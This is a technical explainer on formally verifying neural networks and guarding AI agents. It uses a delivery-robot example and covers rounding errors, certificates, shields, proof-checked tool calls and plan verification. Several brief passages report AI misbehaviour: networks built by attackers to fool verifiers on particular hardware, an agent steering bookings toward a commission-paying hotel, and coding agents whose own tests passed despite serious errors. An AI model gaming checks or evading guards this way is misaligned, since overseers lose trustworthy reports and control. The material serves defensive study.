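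Some export tools run the model once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. Suppose the robot's developer had written the last term of f as an if-statement that adds 0.6·(x − 2.5) only when x is above 2.5. If the tool used a sample reading of 1 m, the exported file would lack that term. A verifier would then prove that the command never exceeds 1.4 m/s, but the running program would command 2.9 m/s at 5 m.

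Export formats also change, and the same operation can have different rules in different versions. ONNX has no formal definition, which makes these differences harder to settle. Other mistakes, such as leaving a network in training mode, change what a program calculates while it still runs normally. George and colleagues point out that a certificate can be valid even when it covers the wrong computation.

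Preprocessing, the code that prepares a network's inputs, can break the link without any change to the network. Suppose a software update makes the robot's sensor report feet instead of metres. A person 2 m away is then at a reading of 6.56, and the network commands

0.4 + 6.56 − 5.56 + 0.6 × 4.06 ≈ 3.8 m/s

The ONNX file is unchanged, so its digital fingerprint still matches the one stored with the proof. To catch this error, the operator also needs a fingerprint of the preprocessing code, or a test that places an object at a known distance and checks the command.

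### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually run networks in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

The robot's network shows this at a reading of 2 m, where the exact command is 1.4 m/s and the last term is 0.

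| Calculation | Intermediate result | Command (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 1.4 |
| 32-bit, (0.4 + 2) − 1 | 2.40000010 | 1.40000010 |
| 32-bit, 0.4 + (2 − 1) | 1 | 1.39999998 |

The contract allows commands up to 1.45, which is 0.05 above the highest exact command, so both versions of the program comply. If the limit were 1.4, the proof about f would still succeed, because the exact command never exceeds 1.4, but the first version of the program would break the contract. The excess would be far too small to endanger anyone, yet the operator's filed statement would be false. An equally small difference can matter more in a classifier, because it can change the answer when two scores are nearly equal.

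In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical error to find inputs that disproved robustness claims a verifier had reported as proved. Szász and colleagues say this approach works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision, and they prove a more general result.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the exact function and *practically sound* if its bounds hold for the network as it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a program that only adds up its inputs.

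For example, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in exact arithmetic. A verifier that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic never has to round, so it computes a bound of exactly 1. If the deployed program instead calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, it returns 0, because the 32-bit format can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and the program rounds it to 2²⁴. The verifier's bound therefore doesn't hold for the program, even though it is correct for the exact sum.

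More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because it only approximates the exact function more closely. Checking every order of addition is impractical, since there are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs and a single unit in a large network may add thousands. Some hardware also divides a sum among processors that finish in an unpredictable order, so the same input can give slightly different outputs on different runs.

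These differences are usually tiny in a network that an honest developer trained. Szász and colleagues show that they can be arbitrarily large in one that an attacker designed, so that a network whose exact function is harmless misbehaves in a particular deployment environment. Such networks misled all of the well-known verifiers they tested. For compliance, this matters most when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. A valid proof about the exact function then gives the buyer no protection against behaviour that appears only on the buyer's hardware.

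### Making a proof cover rounding

One remedy is to reserve part of the margin for rounding errors. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the error, whatever the order of the additions, to about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + ... + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. The robot's network adds four terms. For readings up to 2.1 m, their sizes are at most 0.4, 2.1, 1.1 and 0, which add up to 3.6. The error is therefore at most about 3 × 0.00000006 × 3.6 ≈ 0.00000065 m/s. Storing 0.4 in binary adds a much smaller error. The margin of 0.05 is more than 70,000 times as large as the total, so the proof about f also covers the program, provided the chip really uses 32-bit arithmetic and the program contains no other mistakes.

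This allowance grows with the size of the network. In a common 16-bit format, u is about 0.0005. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the formula allows an error of twice the combined size of the terms, which is too large to prove anything useful. Errors from one layer also pass into the next. Many graphics processors add up 16-bit products in a more precise format, which reduces the error, but the verifier has to take this into account.

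A second remedy is to fix the order of operations in the deployed program and give the verifier the same order. If the verifier also rounds its interval bounds outwards at every step, the bounds cover the program's rounding errors. This works well for the robot, whose network needs only a few operations, but less well for a large model, because a fixed order can prevent the hardware from using its fastest methods.

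Szász and colleagues consider *fixed-point arithmetic* a promising alternative. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.001, the robot's sum at 2 m becomes 400 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,400, and adding the terms in any order gives the same result. Multiplications still need rounding, but each rounding error has a known limit. The developer has to choose a range wide enough that no sum overflows. Converting a trained network to fixed point also changes its function slightly, so the proof has to cover the converted version.

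### Certificates for network proofs

A verifier may contain errors even if it analyses the right function. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that no counterexample exists requires a certificate.

The robot's contract has a very short one. For readings from 0 to 2.1, r(x) = x and r(x − 2.5) = 0, so a counterexample would have to satisfy 0.4 + x − r(x − 1) > 1.45. The certificate splits the range at x = 1:

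1. If x ≤ 1, then r(x − 1) = 0, so a counterexample needs x > 1.05. Combined with x ≤ 1, this gives 1 > 1.05, which is false.
2. If x ≥ 1, then r(x − 1) = x − 1, so a counterexample needs 1.4 > 1.45, which is false.

For larger networks, the certificate is a tree of such splits. Each final branch includes a multiplier for each linear condition. The checker multiplies the conditions by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is a false statement such as 1 > 1.05. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear conditions contradict each other. The checker also confirms that the branches cover every case. It doesn't have to choose the splits or search for the multipliers, which is the computationally demanding part of verification.

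In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates of this kind. On the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Marabou produced them in almost all cases and took little extra time. The original certificate checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could have bugs and rounding errors. Remi Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct there. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors but makes each step slower.

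Certificates can become very large. If a verifier ends with a million branches and each needs 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the certificate is 8 GB. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to size. An auditor can accept this size and checking time for a proof that the operator files once, but they would be inconvenient for a network that the developer retrains every day.

In 2025, Toby Murray and colleagues instead verified the certifying program itself. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks contracts in the code. The program handles classifiers trained to have a small *Lipschitz constant*, a limit L on how fast the difference between two scores can change with the input. If the top score leads every other by at least m, no change to the input smaller than m/L can alter the answer. For example, if the lead is 0.6 and L = 3, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter it.

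The program calculates L once for each network and then makes a quick comparison for each answer, so it needs no branches and no large certificate. However, the developer has to train the network to keep L small, which may make it less accurate. Murray and colleagues also found that earlier, unverified programs of this type were unsound in some circumstances. Some only approximated L, and an estimate that is slightly too low makes an answer look safer than it is.

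AI agents can now write verified checkers too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 built checkers for several kinds of logic solver, though not for neural-network verifiers. They wrote over 44,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. The agents' own tests passed even when the work contained serious errors. One checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output code. The researchers caught such errors with checks that the agents could not influence. A company that asks an agent to write its checker also needs checks outside the agent's control.

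A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but errors can still arise outside the proof. For example, an Imandra proof about the exact function doesn't cover a faulty export, a change of units or the rounding on the robot's chip.

### One definition for running and verifying

TorchLean tries to close several of these gaps at once. Developers define a network once in Lean, in a PyTorch-like style. TorchLean turns supported networks into a *computation graph*, a list of operations in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. Every operation has one mathematical definition in Lean, and TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network and to analyse it.

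The graph can work with different kinds of numbers. For the robot's network, that would give:

| Kind of number | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A command of 1.4 m/s at 2 m | Proofs |
| 32-bit, adding from left to right | A command of 1.40000010 m/s at 2 m | Running the network |
| Intervals | A command from −0.7 to 2.5 m/s for readings from 0 to 2.1 m | Fast bounds |
| Linear bounds | A command of at most 1.4 m/s for the same readings | Tighter bounds |

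All four results come from the same graph, so no export step separates the network that runs from the network in the proof. Lean also rejects a network if one layer's output has the wrong shape for the next layer, a mistake that PyTorch may not catch until the program runs. TorchLean includes a model of how 32-bit arithmetic rounds, for use in proofs, and a version of that arithmetic that can run.

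George and colleagues prove that, for supported graphs, TorchLean correctly calculates derivatives, which measure how the output changes with each input or weight. Training and some properties in scientific applications rely on derivatives. TorchLean can also check certificates from outside verifiers of the CROWN family against the definition of the graph, rather than accepting the verifier's answer. The researchers tried TorchLean on robustness and control examples, and on a selection of problems like those in the annual competition.

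TorchLean also defines attention and other parts of language models. One theorem states that a faster way of organising the attention calculation gives the same result as the standard formula. The theorem covers the mathematical definitions but not the GPU code that performs the calculation.

That GPU code is the largest remaining gap. TorchLean can call programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, but George and colleagues treat them "as runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". These programs may add numbers in a different order or contain bugs. The processor and the software that runs Lean programs also remain in the trusted base. A large language model does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs, so the proof would still not cover most of the computation that produces an answer.

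The benefit also depends on deploying the version defined in Lean. If a company verifies a network in TorchLean but runs a PyTorch copy on its servers, it faces the export problem again and has to show that the two match.

### The robot's deployed network

The robot's operator has an easier option, because the network has only one input. She writes f as a few lines of ordinary code with a fixed order of operations, compiles it and runs it on the robot's chip for every 32-bit reading from 0 to 2.1. At a million readings per second, the test takes around 18 minutes, and it passes if no command exceeds 1.45 m/s.

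This test covers the compiler, the chip's arithmetic and the order of operations, which the proof about f leaves out. It relies on the chip always giving the same output for the same input, and the operator has to repeat the test after any change to the code, the compiler or the chip. She still keeps the proof because it explains why the commands stay low, and she could reuse it for a different number format by recalculating only the rounding error.

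With a second input, the test would take over 30,000 years at the same speed, so the operator would have to rely on the proof, the margin and a certificate.

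## Proving a system that contains an unproved network

The operator has a proof that f meets its contract and a test of the program that runs on the robot, but the speed rule can still fail. The drive follows a command only if the command changes slowly enough, and nothing yet shows that it does. If the operator replaced the distance sensor with a camera, nobody could write an exact specification for the camera's network. Other networks, including every large language model, are too big to verify.

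Engineers can still prove something about the whole system. There are three main ways to do it.

| Approach | What the proof covers | What needs other support | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a condition on the network from a verified physical model | The network meets the condition in every relevant state | The physical model and the sensors | Small networks with measured inputs, such as f |
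| Assume a limit on perception error | The rest of the system is safe while the error stays within the limit | How often the error stays within the limit | Camera networks, which have no exact specification |
| Put a guard around the network | The guarded output complies, whatever the network produces | The guard's own inputs | Networks that are too large to verify or that change often |

### Deriving the network's condition from physics

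*Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a logic for machines whose software makes decisions while they move continuously. The formula [α] p means that p is true after every possible run of the program α. A program can contain differential equations that describe motion, as well as the usual choices and loops.

Suppose the robot drives towards someone who is standing still. With d for the distance and v for the speed, the safety claim is:

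start → [(command; move)*] (d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 1.5)

"Command" stands for any speed the engineer permits, and "move" contains the equations of motion. The star means any number of repetitions, so the formula covers trips of any length.

The proof needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every repetition. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s², a suitable invariant for distances of 2 m or more is:

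v² ≤ 1.5² + 2(d − 2)

The right-hand side is the square of the highest speed from which the robot can slow to 1.5 m/s before it is 2 m away. With exact readings and no delay between them, a controller that keeps its commanded speed below this limit, and at or below 1.5 m/s once d is less than 2, always obeys the speed rule.

The robot's network exceeds the curve at 5 m, where it commands 2.9 m/s and the limit is √8.25 ≈ 2.87 m/s. Even if the robot then brakes at full strength, it reaches the 2 m mark at √(2.9² − 6) ≈ 1.55 m/s. This breaks the rule even though the network satisfies its contract, which covers only readings up to 2.1 m. The same calculation shows that f commands too high a speed at every reading above about 4.89 m. Capping all commands at 2.8 m/s would fix the problem.

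Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method:

1. Engineers describe a *control envelope*, the set of choices a controller may make in each state. For a car following another, the envelope might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only when the gap is large enough.
2. They prove in dL that every sequence of permitted choices is safe, or take such a proof from earlier research.
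3. Software converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted outputs.
4. A verifier checks that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant.

If the verifier finds no counterexample, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the system is safe for unlimited time with the network in control. Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a fixed period, often just seconds, which is too short for a safety claim about a car or a delivery robot.

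The formulas are harder to check than the robot's original contract because they often contain squares and products, as the braking curve does, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues approximate each curve with straight lines and pass the linear queries to an ordinary verifier. They then check any apparent counterexample against the exact formula, so the approximation can't produce a false alarm.

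### The aircraft study

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks for an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes close. Each network has 270 units and chooses among nine pieces of advice. Earlier researchers had used dL to prove a control envelope for this task.

The study covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's own plane and between 6 and 40 seconds from a near-collision. Expanding the conditions naively could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries. The researchers' method needed about 19,000. The results depend on the advice that the system had given just before:

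| Previous advice | Result | Running time (hours) | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
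| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the system had told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switched the advice to an equally steep descent, which led to a near-collision 6 seconds later.

The two "safe" results don't show that the system always warns the pilot when it should, because the analysis excluded cases in which the network outputs "clear of conflict". A less thorough search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for both, so none of the eight cases is safe in general. The study is better evidence that the method finds faults than that these networks are safe to use in flight.

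The faults would be hard to find by testing. In a second experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Network size is the main restriction. The aircraft networks were the largest that the researchers had verified this way. Verifiers for local robustness can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but a safety proof must cover every state the aircraft could be in.

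### Assuming a limit on perception error

For a camera network, engineers can work backwards from the system's safety requirement to find how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate.

The robot's network commands at most 1.45 m/s for every reading up to about 2.58 m. If a person is 2 m away or nearer, a camera could overestimate the distance by up to 0.58 m and the command would still comply. It would also comply if the camera underestimated the distance, because f never commands more than 1.4 m/s at shorter distances. The camera's contract can therefore be much weaker than the 0.1 m limit the operator set for the distance sensor.

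Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automate this calculation:

1. Run the perception network on images for which the true answer is known, and fit a simple formula to its average output.
2. Calculate the largest set of readings around that average for which the rest of the system stays safe, and confirm the result with a program verifier.
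3. Count how often the network's readings fall inside the set.

An auditor needs both a proof that the system is safe when the network's error is within the limit and a measurement of how often the error stays within it. If the robot's operator tested 1,000 images of people within 2 m and 990 readings were at most 0.58 m too high, the limit would be 0.58 m and the measured rate would be 99%.

Hsieh and colleagues tried the method in simulation on a lane-keeping car and a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. The match between the network and the safe set exceeded 90% in some conditions, for example when the lighting and road surface varied little, but was poor in other parts of the range.

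A 90% match would leave one reading in ten unprotected, or about one every second for a camera that takes ten images a second. Hsieh and colleagues point out, however, that physical systems change smoothly, so an occasional wrong reading may do no harm. Suppose the robot is driving at 1.45 m/s and can speed up by at most 0.5 m/s each second. One bad reading that lasts a tenth of a second takes the speed to 1.5 m/s, which is still legal, but a full second of bad readings could take it to 1.95 m/s. The operator therefore also needs to know how often bad readings come in a row.

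*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses sequences of errors in TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it. The analysis divides the possible positions into a small number of states and replaces the camera and network with the probability of each estimate. These probabilities, the controller and the plane's motion together form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A program can then calculate the probability that the plane ever reaches an error state.

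That probability is closer to what a regulator wants than an error rate per image. Its accuracy rests on the chain's assumption that errors depend only on the current position. Glare can last for many images in a row, and a chain that treats the resulting errors as independent would underestimate the probability of long runs of errors.

A limit on perception error can also help define where a system may operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its *perception contracts* specify the positions and conditions in which perception is good enough for the whole system to be safe. The method uses data to refine the contracts and can identify conditions that threaten safety, such as a low sun. An airline could use that finding to decide when the automatic system may land.

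The measurements also have to match the setting where the system is deployed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats checking this as a separate task. Engineers first build a model of perception from samples and use it to prove safety, then check the guarantee against data from the deployment setting.

### Guards, shields and fallback controllers

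A guard avoids the need to know anything about the network. For the robot, one line of code between the network and the drive is enough to enforce the contract, where c is the command:

```
if (!(x > 2.1) && !(c <= 1.45)) c = 1.45;
```

The proof has two cases. If the command is already at or below 1.45, it complies. Otherwise, the line replaces it with 1.45, which also complies. The proof doesn't mention f, so it holds for any network, including a badly trained one.

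The negations guard against "not a number", the special floating-point value that results from an invalid calculation such as 0 divided by 0. Every ordering comparison with this value is false, so the simpler test `x <= 2.1 && c > 1.45` would let a command with this value through to the drive.

The guard also exposes a gap in the contract. A command of −3 m/s is below 1.45 m/s, so the contract allows the robot to reverse past someone at twice the speed limit. This didn't matter for f, which never commands less than 0.4 m/s, but a guard that has to work with any network must limit reverse speed too.

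It still depends on the sensor. If a person is 2 m away and the reading is 5 m, the guard does nothing.

A fixed cap near the person can also take effect too late. Suppose a different network commands 4 m/s until the reading drops to 2.1 m. The guard then lowers the command to 1.45 m/s, but the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and needs almost 7 m to slow to 1.5 m/s. A better guard keeps the command at or below the braking curve from the dL proof at every distance.

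*Shields* generalise this idea. Engineers calculate the states from which the system can remain safe, and the shield blocks any action that would take the system out of those states. Roderick Bloem and colleagues described how to construct shields automatically in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. A *fallback controller* takes over completely instead of correcting single actions. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, an unverified controller runs the machine until it approaches the edge of the region from which a simple, trusted controller can still recover, and the software then switches to the trusted one. Teuber and colleagues suggest switching to a fallback controller in the unsafe regions that their verifier finds and leaving the network in control everywhere else.

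These protections can reduce performance, especially when perception is poor. If a reading can be too high by e metres, the guard has to treat the person as e metres nearer than the reading. The limit at a reading x is then √(2.25 + 2(x − e − 2)). At a reading of 5 m, the limit is 2.84 m/s with the present sensor, whose error is at most 0.1 m, but 2.5 m/s with a sensor whose error can reach 1 m. The robot would then drive more slowly all day to allow for an error that may be rare.

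*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes this trade-off adjustable for a taxiing task like TaxiNet's. The perception network classifies each image as showing the plane in one of 15 positions. Conformal prediction turns that output into a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. A higher probability gives larger sets and leaves fewer permitted actions. If no action is permitted, the plane needs a fallback such as stopping.

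Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that halts on a tram crossing obeys the speed rule but could be hit by a tram, so the operator has to consider where the fallback might stop it.

The operator keeps the proof about f and adds the guard, which stays valid if she retrains the network. The guard also works as an alarm. f never commands more than 1.4 m/s at readings up to 2.1 m, so if the guard changes a command in that range, the program on the robot is not computing f.

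### A proof for every tool call

Nobody can verify the large language model inside an AI agent, so agents need a guard. Someone writing a policy in a language such as Cedar has to work out in advance which calls are safe in every situation. Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the agent to prove that each call respects the contract.

The travel contract limits total spending to 2,000 euros, including fees, and restricts who may receive the passport and which hotels may be chosen. The formal version describes the task with a *state*, which records the money committed so far, the recipients of the passport, the bookings and the hotel ratings. Each tool has a *model* that lists every state that could occur during or after a call, including failures and half-finished payments.

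When the agent requests a call, the Airlock forms the statement to be proved. The agent may not see the whole state, so the statement covers every compliant state that fits what it can see. For each of those states:

1. The tool's model must allow at least one outcome.
2. Every outcome that the model allows must satisfy the contract's clauses.

Without the first condition, a model could allow no outcome, and the second condition would then be true automatically, just as every network satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold.

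Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the process with a travel agency's agent that doesn't always act in the client's interest:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected | The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement is false |
| Rate the Belvedere | 5 out of 10 | – |
| Rate the Belvedere again | 5 out of 10 | The first rating stays on record |
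| Rate the Aurora | 8 out of 10 | – |
| Book the Aurora for one night at up to 900 euros | Accepted | The rating is at least 7 and the total is within budget |
| Collect the agency's payment | Rejected | The visa is still pending |

After the Aurora booking, the total is 900 euros. If the agent makes a further booking with a cap of m euros at a suitable hotel, the total in the model can be anything from 900 to 900 + m. The budget part of the statement is therefore 900 + m ≤ 2,000, which the agent can prove only if m is at most 1,100. A request with a cap of 1,200 fails even if the hotel would have charged less. The contract sets no limit per night, so the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

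Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the world may change meanwhile. Between calls, the Airlock runs a short routine that monitors the contract and can end it. The agent specifies how many rounds of this routine its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state that could arise in those rounds. If the agent takes longer, the request expires.

Payment works the same way. The Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency and releases the money when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has arrived. The client can't block the payment at that point. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the client.

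### What the theorems guarantee and what they assume

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including during calls. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a compliant state, and both the Airlock's own routine and every call with an accepted proof preserve compliance. The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its requests, so it also covers malicious agents.

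Other theorems cover how the contract ends. It can close in only one way, and the agency receives payment only if the goal has been met. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. No theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and the money goes back to the client.

Extending these results from the records to the real world takes seven assumptions, none of them about the agent's intentions:

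| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
| The tool models cover everything a call can do | A hotel charges more than the cap |
| The Airlock's own routine starts the contract properly and keeps it compliant | The routine ends the contract too late to meet the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes a call's input after the proof check |
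| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as held |
| The clauses capture what the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock | The agent has its own network connection |

The last assumption makes the guarantee independent of the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent in a sandbox without access to passwords or the internet. The Airlock keeps the passport and never shows its contents to the agent. An easily overlooked leak occurs if the language model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent sees.

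Clauses that need judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough, rely on an *expert*, a fixed model and prompt that both parties accept at signing. A hotel could write its description to get a favourable judgement from that model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on deliberately misleading examples, fixing the evidence it receives and limiting repeated requests, which should make manipulation harder.

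The definitions and proofs have been checked in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether agents can find the required proofs in time and at a reasonable cost.

### Verifying a whole plan in advance

A check on each tool call can block an action without helping the agent finish its task. An agent might cancel a customer's flight and only then discover that it isn't allowed to book the replacement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by verifying the agent's plan before it calls any tool.

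Soteria uses two kinds of rule. A tool contract states what a single call requires and returns. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. A policy specification restricts the order of calls or the flow of data between them. One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling a trip, to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. Another requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so the agent can't invent it.

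The agent writes its plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and the verifier Dafny checks three things:

1. Every tool call meets the tool's requirements.
2. The plan can't get stuck partway.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and then cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because the plan never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. Soteria reports the fault to the planner, which can try up to eight more times. If no plan passes every check, the agent continues with the one that passed the most.

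The language model may depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks every call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then return to the plan to find a permitted next step.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, the results were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed with no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
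|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 50 | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Retail customer service | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files, documents and terminal commands) | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Across all models and benchmarks, Soteria raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. In customer service, it completed more tasks than the unguarded agent, even counting those the unguarded agent completed with violations, which suggests that the plan itself was useful. On Toolathlon, however, Soteria reduced task completion, with Opus falling from 30.2% without a guardrail to 18.6% with Soteria.

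He and colleagues also report that no run with Soteria broke a rule, whereas the best alternative avoided violations in 93% of tasks. This result is less informative than the completion rates because the researchers count violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should get a perfect score. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score shows that Soteria enforces its rules, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

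A further experiment on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 46% | 32% |
| With reusable, verified sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 62% |

These figures are again shares of tasks completed without a violation. The monitor made the largest difference, and verification alone made very little. Sub-plans helped partly because they made plans easier to verify. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

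Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. For Opus, the cost of running an airline task rose from about 32 cents to 80 cents because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The cost of a Toolathlon task, which needed only one plan, fell from 97 cents to 43 cents.

### What the tool models leave out

Both systems protect only what their descriptions of the tools cover. If a tool's description records who receives an email but not what the email contains, an agent could promise a permitted recipient a refund that the company doesn't allow, and every check would succeed. A payment service that adds an undisclosed fee would cause the same kind of failure.

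He et al. acknowledge that their plan verification assumes accurate tool contracts. Their partial solution is to compare each tool's result with its contract and stop the run if the two don't match. This check can catch a payment tool that returns no confirmation number, but it can't undo the payment or detect effects that the tool doesn't report.

Ciliberto and colleagues reply that a model may include outcomes that never happen, as long as it omits none that can. Engineers can also design a tool so that its model is easier to justify. In one example, the Airlock alone holds the payment password and records every instruction before sending it, so the record includes every instruction the bank could act on, even if the connection fails. Engineers can reuse the argument for such a tool in many contracts. For whatever remains uncertain, the parties name someone responsible, add tests or monitoring,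 or accept the risk openly.

This reply works well for tools with limited effects, such as a payment tool with a spending cap, but less well for tools that run arbitrary commands or send free text. A narrow model of such a tool will miss some effects, but a model broad enough to include them all may contain a violation for every call, so the agent could never use the tool. The practical solution is often to replace the tool with a more limited one. For example, an agent limited to ten approved messages is less flexible than one that writes its own, but engineers can list everything it might send.

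## Attaching a proof to an assurance case

The robot's operator now has a proof about f, an exhaustive test of the program that computes it, and a guard. An inspector can't tell from these files alone whether the robot obeys the speed rule, so the assurance case has to connect them to the rule. The connection can be loose, such as a file name in a diagram, or tight, such as a link that software checks.

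### The elements of the Goal Structuring Notation

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, a method for developing safety-critical systems around an assurance case, list the main elements of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN):

| Element | Role | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The network commands at most 1.45 m/s at readings up to 2.1 m |
| Strategy | How smaller goals support a larger one | Combine the contracts of the sensor, network and drive |
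| Solution | A reference to evidence | The proof file |
| Context | Information that fixes what a goal means | The operator's definition of "person" |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true | The site has no steep slopes |
| Justification | A reason for a choice | Why the sensor's error limit is 0.1 m |

"SupportedBy" arrows connect a goal to the strategies, smaller goals and solutions beneath it. "InContextOf" arrows attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet.

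A claim about a proof needs several of these elements. Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* gives the example of a claim that a software function is correct. The argument should add the function's specification as context, the validity of that specification as an assumption, and a justification of why the function matters for safety.

In GSN, a solution can support a goal but not an assumption, so an assumption that needs evidence must become a goal. In the case study by Wei and colleagues, an underwater vehicle must slow to 0.1 m/s when it detects an obstacle nearby. The argument assumes that no human operator is in control, because another part of the case covers human control. It treats the claims about the sensors and the autopilot as goals, with their support in separate modules. If either module lacks evidence, the argument about slowing down is incomplete.

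### Where the proof enters the robot's case

An argument pattern by Denney and Pai shows where a proof belongs. To argue that a system meets a requirement by formal proof, an engineer supports three claims:

1. The formal model represents the system.
2. The formula expresses the requirement.
3. The model satisfies the formula.

A proof supports only the third claim. People usually establish the first two by review. For the robot, the operator can also test the first. Her case looks like this:

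```
Goal 1: The robot keeps to 1.5 m/s within 2 m of a person
  Strategy: combine the components' contracts
    Goal 2: The sensor's reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance
      Solution: calibration measurements
    Goal 3: The network commands at most 1.45 m/s at readings up to 2.1 m
      Strategy: argue from a formal model
        Goal 4: The program's commands are within 0.04 m/s of f(x)
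          Solution: rounding-error calculation and export test
        Goal 5: Goals 4 and 6 together express the network's contract
          Solution: signed review
        Goal 6: f(x) is at most 1.41 for every x from 0 to 2.1
          Solution: the proof node
    Goal 7: The wheel speed is within 0.05 m/s of a slowly changing command
      Solution: drive tests
    Goal 8: The command changes slowly enough for the drive to follow
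      (undeveloped)
```

Goal 6 uses a limit of 1.41 instead of 1.45 to leave room for the program's errors. A proof that f(x) is at most 1.45 would not be enough, because a rounding error could push the program's command slightly over the limit. The operator can't use f's calculated maximum of 1.4 either, because the network file stores 0.4 as a 32-bit number, about 0.400000006, which puts the maximum of the function in the file slightly above 1.4.

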